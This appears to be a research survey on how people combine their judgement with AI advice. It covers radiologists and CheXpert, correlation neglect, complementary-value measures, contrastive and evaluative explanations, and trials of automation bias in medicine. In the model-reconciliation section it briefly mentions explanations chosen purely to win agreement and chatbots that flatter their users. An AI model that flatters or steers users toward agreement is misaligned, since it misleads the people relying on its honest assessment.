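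In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*, the opposite of the automation bias that doctors have shown with mammograms and tissue slides. But automation neglect can't explain why the AI's predictions did harm, because someone who adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up closer to the best answer than if they hadn't adjusted it.

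The harm came from a second error, in which the radiologists treated CheXpert's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts the chance for this patient at 40%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's 30% is evidence for the condition, because it is well above 10%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would raise their estimate from 40% to about 50%. But the AI's prediction is based partly on the same shadow that worried the radiologist. If the AI usually gives about 50% to images that worry this radiologist and turn out to show the condition, 30% is a reason for the radiologist to lower their estimate.

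In 22.5% of the readings, assuming independence meant updating in the wrong direction like this, and seeing the prediction made the radiologists less accurate. In another 25.1%, it meant updating in the right direction by no more than the evidence justified, and they became more accurate. In the rest, it could make them update too far, and their accuracy fell slightly on average. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis, but their model predicted harm where they observed it, and the alternatives they tested did not.

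The researchers then worked out who should read each X-ray for cloudy areas in the lungs, given CheXpert's prediction, the cost of a missed diagnosis and about $10 for a radiologist's time. Even when a missed diagnosis was very costly, the best policy involved radiologists in only 51% of cases, and in most of those they did better without seeing the prediction. It was usually best to let either the AI or the radiologist decide alone. However, radiologists might behave differently under this policy, because if they knew that the AI kept the easy cases, they would expect the ones they received to be difficult.

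### Counting the same evidence twice

Treating two sources as independent when they share information is called *correlation neglect*. Its simplest effect is overconfidence. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each estimate the width of a patient's heart, and each has an error variance of 1 (the variance here is the average squared error). If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the average of the two estimates has a variance of

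(1 + 1 + 2ρ) / 4

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is 0.5. If their correlation is 0.8, the variance is 0.9, so the second estimate adds very little. A reader who assumes independence still believes that the second estimate halved the variance. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range that this reader expects to contain the true width 95% of the time will contain it only about 86% of the time.

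Overconfidence can also change a decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If their errors are independent, two flags mean an 83.1% chance. But if the AI always flags the same patients as the doctor, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who mistook those two flags for independent evidence might start a dangerous treatment. Similarly, matching reports from two Patriot batteries apparently made commanders more confident in a missile that did not exist.

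Correlation neglect can also make the estimate itself worse. Amin and colleagues define *overlap* as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The person in their model knows how accurate each source is and weights it accordingly, but ignores the overlap. If the person has no other information, the expected squared error is

1 / (h + a) + 2 × overlap × a / (h + a)²

Here h and a are the *precisions* of the person and the AI, meaning 1 divided by their error variances. The first term is the error if the sources were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. With both precisions at 1 and an overlap of 0.8, the total is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, as before.

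The table keeps the overlap at 0.8 and the person's own error variance at 1, and makes the AI steadily more accurate.

| AI's error variance | Assisted person's error variance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

Lowering the AI's variance from 10 to 4 makes the assisted person slightly less accurate. An AI in this range mostly repeats, with more noise, cues that the person has already counted, and the person gives the repetition more weight as the AI improves. Further improvement helps once the AI's variance is below about 4.3, and the person does better with the AI than without it once the variance is below about 1.7. In this model, this kind of harm occurs only if the overlap is more than one half and the AI is less accurate than the person.

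Once an AI is accurate enough, it does better alone than with a person who keeps double-counting, although an ideal reader with any information of their own could always improve on it. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually outperform collaboration unless people get better at using AI.

Their model shows how harm can arise, but it is a poor guide to how much harm to expect in radiology. Agarwal's radiologists gave the AI much less weight than its accuracy warranted, which would have limited the double-counting.

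### Measuring what people have not used

A hospital choosing between AI systems therefore needs to know how much each would add to its radiologists' judgement, as well as how accurate each is. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure this in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*. While Vista's EVDI relied on trainers to describe what operators believed, Guo and colleagues start from records of past decisions. They reason that any information people use will eventually show up in their decisions.

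Let R(X) be the best average score that an ideal decider could reach knowing only X. The complementary value of a signal V, such as an AI prediction, given people's decisions D, is

complementary value = R(D and V) − R(D)

In an invented example, radiologists mark 100 X-rays as "uncertain", and 40 of those patients turn out to have the disease. Each forecast scores 1 − (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. An ideal decider who sees only the radiologists' marks forecasts 40% for everyone and averages 0.76. An AI then gives 20 of the patients an 80% chance of disease and the other 80 a 30% chance, and both figures are accurate. An ideal decider who sees both the marks and the AI's predictions averages 0.80. The gain of 0.04 is the AI's complementary value. An AI that only reproduced the radiologists' marks would have a complementary value of zero, however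 accurate the marks were.

Guo and colleagues estimate this from real data by training one model to predict the outcome from people's decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal together. For each recorded case, they find the best action according to each model and score both actions against the actual outcome. The average difference in score is the complementary value. They must test the models on cases not used in training, or the estimate will include value from chance patterns.

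The result is a ceiling on how much people could gain. Agarwal's radiologists gained nothing on average, even though CheXpert had information to add.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to records from a Boston hospital, where blood tests showed which patients probably had heart trouble. This outcome did not depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray. Each of five AI models added at least 20% of the total available information value beyond what the radiologists' reports contained, and the reports added information to every model. One model was the most informative regardless of how the researchers weighed missed cases against false alarms.

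Those figures may overstate what the radiologists missed. To make the calculation manageable, Guo and colleagues reduced each written report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", so any subtler information in the report counted as unused. The radiologists also were not asked to predict the blood tests, and none of them saw the AI's predictions.

A second dataset comes from an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI prediction. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's first judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions, so they left much of the information unused even though they had seen it.

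### Highlighting what the person has missed

The measure also works for single cases. In the invented example, an 80% prediction improves the expected score by 0.16 over the 40% forecast, while a 30% prediction improves it by only 0.01. An aid could therefore flag the first prediction but not the second.

Guo and colleagues used this to build a new kind of explanation. A standard method called SHAP divides an AI's prediction among its inputs, showing, for example, how much a garage added to a house's predicted price. Their version instead divides up the complementary value, highlighting the inputs that gave the AI information missing from people's own decisions.

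They tested it with 421 people who estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six facts, with some noise added, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.30% and 14.51%, but the six-fact AI had much more complementary value.

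The table shows how many percentage points the AI's help took off people's average error.

| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with six facts | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI with four facts | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the six-fact AI, highlighting improved people's estimates by about one point more than SHAP alone did, and the difference was statistically significant. Highlighting seems to have helped people use the AI by showing them where it had information they lacked.

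The other results are less encouraging. Complementary value was supposed to predict which AI would help people more, but across all the explanations the difference between the two AIs was not significant. Without any explanation, people did slightly better with the AI that had less to add. Highlights also gave the worst result with that AI, perhaps because they drew attention to facts that people had already taken into account. Guo and colleagues also created the gap in people's knowledge themselves, by disguising two of the facts, whereas in a hospital they would have to discover it.

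### When people and AI together beat both

Agarwal's radiologists are a typical case, according to *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The paper combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it expresses each result as a difference in scores divided by how much scores typically varied.

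People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on this scale. But they did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.23, so on average there was no complementary performance. The loss was 0.27 for decisions, where people chose among fixed options. For creative tasks such as writing, there was an apparent gain of 0.19, which could have been due to chance.

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One study in the analysis found both patterns using the same set-up and two AIs that were each 73% accurate. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. When asked which hotel reviews were fake, they judged only 55% correctly alone and 69% with the AI, which was still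 worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI. That is plausible, but the comparison between experiments can't prove it. Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. A person who is much less accurate than the AI has few correct answers to contribute, so almost any disagreement is likely to lower the score.

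Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so they may have missed errors the agents made.

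Two findings in the update could matter for designers. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which the earlier analysis had too few experiments to test properly. AI help also improved people's performance more when the AI explained its answers, though the earlier analysis had found that explanations made no clear difference. Both findings are correlations across very different experiments, and explanations did not reliably help people using the AI do better than the AI alone.

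How an AI expresses doubt may also matter. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people worked with AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better an AI's confidence did this, the more likely people using it were to do better than they or the AI did alone. JamBayes had already used question marks to express doubt.

Another option is to pool separate diagnoses, so that no doctor has to decide how much weight to give the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. Amin's model also predicts the largest gains in this low-overlap situation.

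### What one radiologist knows today

Past decisions show which information people used on average, but not what a particular radiologist has noticed in the X-ray on the screen. In the house-price experiment, Guo and colleagues computed the highlights from other people's earlier guesses, so everyone who saw the same house with the same AI and explanation got the same highlights, whatever they had guessed themselves.

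In Agarwal's experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with the AI's predictions and the rest did not. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 of these radiologists and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

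The same people also change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and by the second year only 12%. Some rejected half of its flags while others accepted nearly all of them. A user model built from the first year's decisions would have been out of date by the second. (The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned when to trust the AI, or that they had stopped checking.)

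Like JamBayes with its single commuter model, an aid that relies on an average radiologist can prompt individuals too little or too much. If 95% of radiologists notice an enlarged heart, that sign's complementary value is close to zero, so the 5% who miss it get no prompt. A specialist who always checks for a rarer sign still has to read a highlight about it, because most colleagues overlook it.

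Even a complete record of a radiologist's decisions would not always show whether a highlight from the AI aid would help. A radiologist who saw a faint shadow and judged it harmless may write the same report as one who never saw it.

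## An experiment with explanations that predict the user's mistake

An aid that cannot detect what a particular person has noticed can still predict what most people would answer and explain why its own answer is better. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested such explanations with 628 people online. People who saw them later did better at the task without help than people who saw ordinary explanations. But they followed the AI's wrong advice just as often.

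An ordinary explanation gives the reasons for the aid's answer ("why P"). Buçinca and colleagues call this *unilateral*. A *contrastive* explanation gives the reasons for choosing that answer over the one the person expected, called the *foil* ("why P rather than Q"). Suppose a doctor plans to prescribe medication B and the aid recommends A. A list of A's advantages is little help if B has most of them too. The doctor needs to know that A is less likely to interact with the patient's other drugs.

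Contrastive explanations can also be shorter than full ones. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested software that explains its own actions and found that as the full explanations grew longer, the median length of the contrastive ones did not change.

Earlier programs usually used the AI's second choice as the foil, or asked the user for one. But an AI's second choice may not be what a person would choose. In the exercise task that Buçinca and colleagues used, the two differed about 37% of the time.

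### Choosing an exercise for Natalie

Participants read about fictional people and chose the best of seven exercises for each. One of these people, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities. The AI suggests pilates. A message on the screen adds that many people would choose resistance training, and explains why pilates is better. Four modules produce the message.

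The first is the task model, which chooses the AI's answer. It scores each exercise on how well its intensity, benefits and setting suit the person. The weights in this score came from rankings by an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement.

The second module is a user model, which chooses the foil. It uses the same scoring formula, but with weights learned from 100 unaided choices by 20 laypeople. The foil is the exercise, other than the AI's answer, with the highest score under these weights. When the AI is right, the foil is therefore the most likely mistake.

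This model of the average layperson was better at the task than most laypeople. It agreed with the expert model for 60% of a new set of characters, while individuals chose correctly only about 30% of the time. When the two models agreed, the program used the user model's second choice as the foil, but still presented that exercise as what many people would choose.

The third module finds where the two exercises differ. For each feature, it multiplies the expert's weight by how well each exercise fits, then subtracts one result from the other. The scores below are invented, but they lead to the explanation that participants saw.

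| Feature | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Improves flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Indoor and group setting | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | +2 |

The fourth module uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to turn the differences into prose. It writes that resistance training may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. It leaves out intensity and setting, on which the two exercises are equal. The one-sided explanation for Natalie covered all of these features, including those that resistance training shared. GPT-4 did not choose the exercises or the points of difference, which limited what it could make up.

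### What people learned

Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. One group had no AI, and another saw one-sided explanations. A third saw contrasts with the predicted foil, and a fourth saw contrasts with a foil picked at random from the other six exercises. The last group gave their own answer first, then saw a contrast with that answer and could change it.

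The table gives scores on the last five questions, adjusted for scores on the first five. The effect size, *d*, is the gap between two groups relative to how much individual scores vary.

| Group | Correct afterwards, without help | *d* compared with no AI | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | | |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 0.30 (not significant) | 58% |
| Contrast with predicted foil | 47% | 0.65 | 58% |
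| Contrast with random foil | 41% | 0.40 | 54% |
| Own answer first, then contrast | 43% | 0.47 | 59% |

The main result is the gap between 47% and 39%, which has a *d* of 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the predicted-foil group would outscore a random person from the one-sided group about 60% of the time. The average gain was 0.4 of a question on a five-question test.

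This gain came without a clear loss of accuracy while people had the AI's help. They got 56% of those questions right with predicted foils and 58% with one-sided explanations, compared with 31% for people without AI. The *d* for accuracy was −0.15, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.10, so a small loss is still possible.

The benefit of predicting the foil is less certain. Predicted foils beat random ones by six points (*d* = 0.26), but after correction for multiple comparisons the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The comparison was demanding because about one random foil in six would have matched the predicted foil, and many of the others were reasonable choices. People with random foils saw the same layout but learned little more than those with one-sided explanations, which suggests the layout alone did not produce the gain.

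When people answered first, the program had their actual foil and did not need to predict it. These people learned about as much as those with predicted foils, and the groups did not differ measurably in how much they enjoyed the task. But those who answered first felt less competent and less connected to the AI (a measure that included trust) than the other groups with AI. They also felt they had less choice than people who saw a contrast before answering. How competent people felt was uncorrelated with how much they learned.

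The benefits were uneven. With predicted foils, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low. The comparisons with the unaided group need some caution, because the researchers excluded people who performed close to chance only from the groups that had AI.

These results come from laypeople who learned simple facts about exercise and were tested straight afterwards. The experiment didn't check what they remembered a week later, and nobody's health depended on their answers. Experts may also respond differently. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors often overrode an AI's correct judgements about tutoring, while people who had never tutored tended to accept them. An aid for experts would at least need foils based on experts' mistakes, which may be rarer and harder to predict.

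### Why wrong advice still got through

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who answered the same questions without AI. Contrastive explanations did not measurably prevent this.

The design of the experiment may be partly responsible. On the four questions where the AI was wrong, its suggestion was the most likely human mistake and the foil was the second most likely, so the explanation gave participants reasons to prefer one wrong answer over another. In practice, the foil would sometimes be right when the AI was wrong, and the experiment did not test whether that would help. Even then, the explanation would give reasons for choosing the AI's answer over the correct one.

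Showing people a likely mistake can also encourage it. Participants who rejected the AI's suggestion were more likely to choose the foil if it was on the screen, and they chose random foils as often as predicted ones.

Ordinary explanations often fail to reduce overreliance too, partly because people don't study them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that most people won't make the effort to check every explanation. Instead, people form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of explanations can improve that impression.

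A second reason would apply even to someone who read every word of an explanation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, points out that these explanations, including contrastive ones, offer evidence for the recommended answer and against the others. Reading one carefully may therefore make someone more convinced of a wrong answer. Designers can address inattention by making people think, but they need to change the explanations themselves if the content is one-sided.

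Explanations sometimes help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive text and found that all three types of explanation improved people's decisions.

### The smallest set of missing facts

Researchers in AI planning, which deals with choosing sequences of actions, had already formalized the idea of explaining what the user is missing. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts with two models of the same task, the robot's and the user's. If the robot's best plan looks poor in the user's model, the robot looks for the fewest corrections to that model that would make the plan look best.

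The example is Fetch, a robot that has to carry a block to another place. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. The user sees no reason to tuck in the arm because they don't know that the robot can topple if it moves with its arm out. Once they learn that moving requires a tucked arm, they can't find a shorter plan than the robot's.

Let H be the user's model, P the robot's plan and E a set of facts from the robot's model. E is a complete explanation if

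cost(P | H + E) = lowest cost of any plan, given H + E

The smallest such E is a *minimally complete explanation*. A program can find it by starting from the user's model and trying corrections until the two sides are equal.

The smallest explanation may no longer be enough once the user learns more about the robot. Fetch also has to crouch before moving, and it does so automatically when it tucks in its arm. The user knows neither fact. If they later learn only that moving requires a crouch, the plan will look wrong again, because no step in it seems to lower the robot. Explaining from the start that tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch would prevent this, but would make the explanation longer.

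There may also be several smallest explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some of them more than others, even when the explanations are equivalent in theory. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether a plan has to look like the best one. For some systems that mix continuous motion with discrete steps, no general method can find the best plan.

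The exercise program's user model only predicted which exercise people would choose. It did not identify the belief behind the choice, and the program's contrast module used only the expert's weights. One person might pick resistance training for Natalie because they don't know that pilates improves flexibility. Another might know this but think muscle matters more. Both would get the same explanation, although the second person already knows the fact it supplies.

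Model reconciliation could treat these two people differently, but only if the aid already had an accurate model of each. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the aid had such a model, but noted that a real system would have to learn it. In *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2023) found the same assumption throughout the work they surveyed on correcting a user's understanding of a task.

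The method also takes the robot's model to be right. If it is wrong, the shortest route to agreement may be to replace one of the user's true beliefs with a false one. (A designer could also choose explanations purely to win agreement, a concern that returns with chatbots that flatter their users.)

### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* targets inattention directly by interrupting quick judgements at the moment of decision. Doctors already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in 2021. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The researchers tried three designs, in which people had to click to see the AI's suggestion, give their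 own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with forcing and 64% with ordinary explanations. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% with ordinary explanations. But people without any AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the questions, forcing made no measurable difference to accuracy. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to trust and like a design less when they did better at resisting its wrong suggestions.

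In the 2025 experiment, people who gave their own answer first were using one of these forcing designs, yet they followed wrong advice as often as everyone else. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the contrastive explanation cancelled the benefit by giving reasons why the person's answer was worse. That is plausible, and it means a more relevant explanation can be more dangerous when the AI is wrong.

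### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller's solution is to leave out the recommendation. He describes two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always says what to do and why, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives evidence for and against it. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. He calls Prudence's approach *evaluative AI*. He recommends it for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider, so it would not have suited a Patriot crew with one minute to act.

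Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled comparison. Participants judged whether a house's price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence about it. Another saw that evidence with the prediction hidden. The evaluative group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction. Each fact about the house had a weight:

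weight = log [ P(fact | this price) / P(fact | the other prices) ]

A positive weight supports the price and a negative one counts against it. The US Navy's "basis for assessment" panel listed evidence on both sides but did not weight it.

The evaluative group made more accurate decisions than the other two. They followed wrong predictions less often than people who saw a recommendation, but they also followed correct ones slightly less often. They could still work out the AI's prediction, because it was the price whose weights added up to the highest total. Removing the recommendation may have helped mainly by making people look at the evidence before they knew the AI's answer.

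In a later experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same whether people got a recommendation, evidence alone or no AI help. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present. People who only explored the evidence kept roughly the same standard as those without AI, and took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people given a plain recommendation.

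Benk and Miller call the lower standard for saying yes a "hidden bias". It would matter in forensic analysis, where a wrong "yes" could mean accusing an innocent person. In the word task it was not clearly a fault, because people without AI were very reluctant to say yes, and the lower standard brought those using AI closer to neutral. Evaluative AI remains mostly a research proposal. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sets out a long-term agenda for building such systems on formal models of argument.

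### Hints for doctors and documents for fact-checkers

An aid can also offer separate pieces of information for people to use in their own reasoning. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, call these *reasoning cues*. They tested eight kinds with 25 intensive-care doctors, who thought aloud about real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The cues included a patient's unusual features, predicted risks and what other doctors had done for similar patients.

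For one patient, every version of the aid mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw the aid, 12 considered starting them, and nine of those 12 decided to. Only one of the six doctors without the aid considered them. As with the foils, naming an option made people more likely to think of it. The study did not establish whether diuretics were the better treatment.

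Other cues prompted doctors to think further but did not determine what they concluded. One flagged another patient's history of heart-valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluids. Four of the five doctors who saw it looked for more evidence, then concluded that the disease had resolved and she could safely have more fluid. A cue listing how a patient resembled similar patients had no visible influence, perhaps because it contained nothing unexpected.

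One doctor wanted the aid to "predict what I'm gonna do" and remove the options that no reasonable doctor would choose. If the aid predicted wrongly, it could remove an option the doctor needed to consider.

The simplest alternative is to give people the AI's sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to check eight factual claims with an AI's verdict and two source documents, which they could open on the same screen. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

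People used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and neither type of explanation made a measurable difference. They said they had relied on the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than on anything else. That doesn't prove the documents reduced overreliance, because every group had them. The 35.7% also isn't directly comparable with the 58% in the exercise task, because rejecting the AI's answer there meant having to find a better one.

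The explanations led people to read less. Without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% of those who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and 57% of those who saw an explanation of its verdict. Some people seem to have read the explanation instead of the documents. This saves time if the explanation is accurate, but makes a mistake in it harder to catch.

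## Trials of doctors who diagnose with a language model

In mid-2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Researchers had planted errors in some of the advice offered to half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, as Qazi and colleagues report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

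All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models that taught them to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each had 75 minutes for six cases and could use ordinary medical references as well as recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In the group with planted errors, three of the six recommendations contained clinically important errors. Doctors earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, giving the findings for and against each, choosing the most likely one and proposing next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). The three doctors who marked the answers did not know which group each came from.

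After statistical adjustment, the gap between the groups was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap for the doctors' top diagnosis alone was 18.3 points.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the error group was sound. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors also had no effect on the doctors who didn't consult it, the gap on the faulty cases was about 40 points among those who did. Both assumptions are rough. For example, a doctor who spotted one error may have then distrusted good advice.

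The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of the gap between the groups was harm from the wrong advice. That advice may have lowered the error group's scores below what those doctors would have managed alone. Sound advice may also have raised the other group's scores, a benefit that the error group missed in three cases.

### Misled by AI, or misled by wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection, that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. A doctor may also follow a confident but mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter. If so, the trial measured how doctors respond to bad information in general, and it may have made no difference that the information came from a machine.

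A fair test would give doctors the same cases and the same recommendations, errors included, and randomise only the stated source. Some doctors would be told that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a senior colleague with the same record of accuracy. A third group would get the cases without advice, and comparison with this group would show how much harm the wrong advice did. Any extra harm under the ChatGPT label would be automation bias in the strict sense. Warnings about AI would help if doctors defer to machines in particular, but would not address the problem if doctors check no one's advice carefully.

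*AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 372 general practitioners in Denmark. The doctors estimated the chance that each of six fictional patients had a urinary tract infection, then saw a positive or negative test result and estimated again. Some doctors believed the result came from an AI tool, and others believed it came from a dipstick, the strip that general practices use to test urine. The researchers told both groups that the result would be positive for 80% of infected patients and negative for 60% of uninfected ones.

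The doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of those who had it practically ignored it. In this experiment, the AI label made doctors less deferential. This only partly supports Zwaan and colleagues, because Danish doctors have used dipsticks for years and the difference may reflect familiarity. A one-word result also lacks the fluent reasoning that may make a language model persuasive.

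The doctors also misjudged how much the AI's result should change their estimate of infection. With the stated accuracy, a positive result doubles the odds of infection (0.8 / 0.4 = 2), while a negative result divides them by three (0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3). A doctor who starts at 50% should move up to 67% or down to 25%. Doctors with the dipstick allowed for this difference. Doctors with the AI responded about correctly to positive results but too weakly to negative ones, and they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Relying too little on an AI can therefore harm patients too, in this case because they get antibiotics they probably don't need.

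Two experiments with 223 doctors further support the objection. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked doctors to treat 60 fictional patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. The doctors saw each outcome immediately, so they could have discovered that the labels made no difference, but they generally trusted the labels and struggled to learn from the outcomes. In the second experiment, the doctors also failed to notice that the drug had no effect on any patient.

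One reason is that following a wrong label produces evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose a doctor gives the drug to 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 18 of the 30 others. About 20 patients in the first group will recover and about 15 in the second, only because more of the first group got an effective drug. The doctor would have to compare treated with untreated patients in each group to see that the drug works equally well for both, which is hard with only three untreated patients in the first group.

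Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier study with members of the public that did not describe the labels as an AI's work. In the first of the new experiments, the doctors' opinions of the AI's reliability did not predict how closely their treatment followed its labels. Both results suggest that an authoritative label was enough to produce the pattern. However, the task gave the doctors no symptoms or test results to compare with the labels, and it is reasonable to trust a classification at first when there is no other evidence.

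### Correct readings that advice overturned

Concern about how doctors respond to wrong AI advice is older than these trials. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

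| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did almost the opposite, giving a real AI too little weight. The ten correct suggestions at the start may explain some of the difference, and so may the form of the advice, because a single category is easier to adopt than a probability. According to the review, the figures should not be applied to practice, because the researchers invented the AI's suggestions.

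In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI with its natural errors. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. These percentages matter because a DNA test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common test.

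The AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But in 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and overturned 38 correct judgements. Those 38, 7% of the assisted assessments, are what Rosbach and colleagues report as automation bias.

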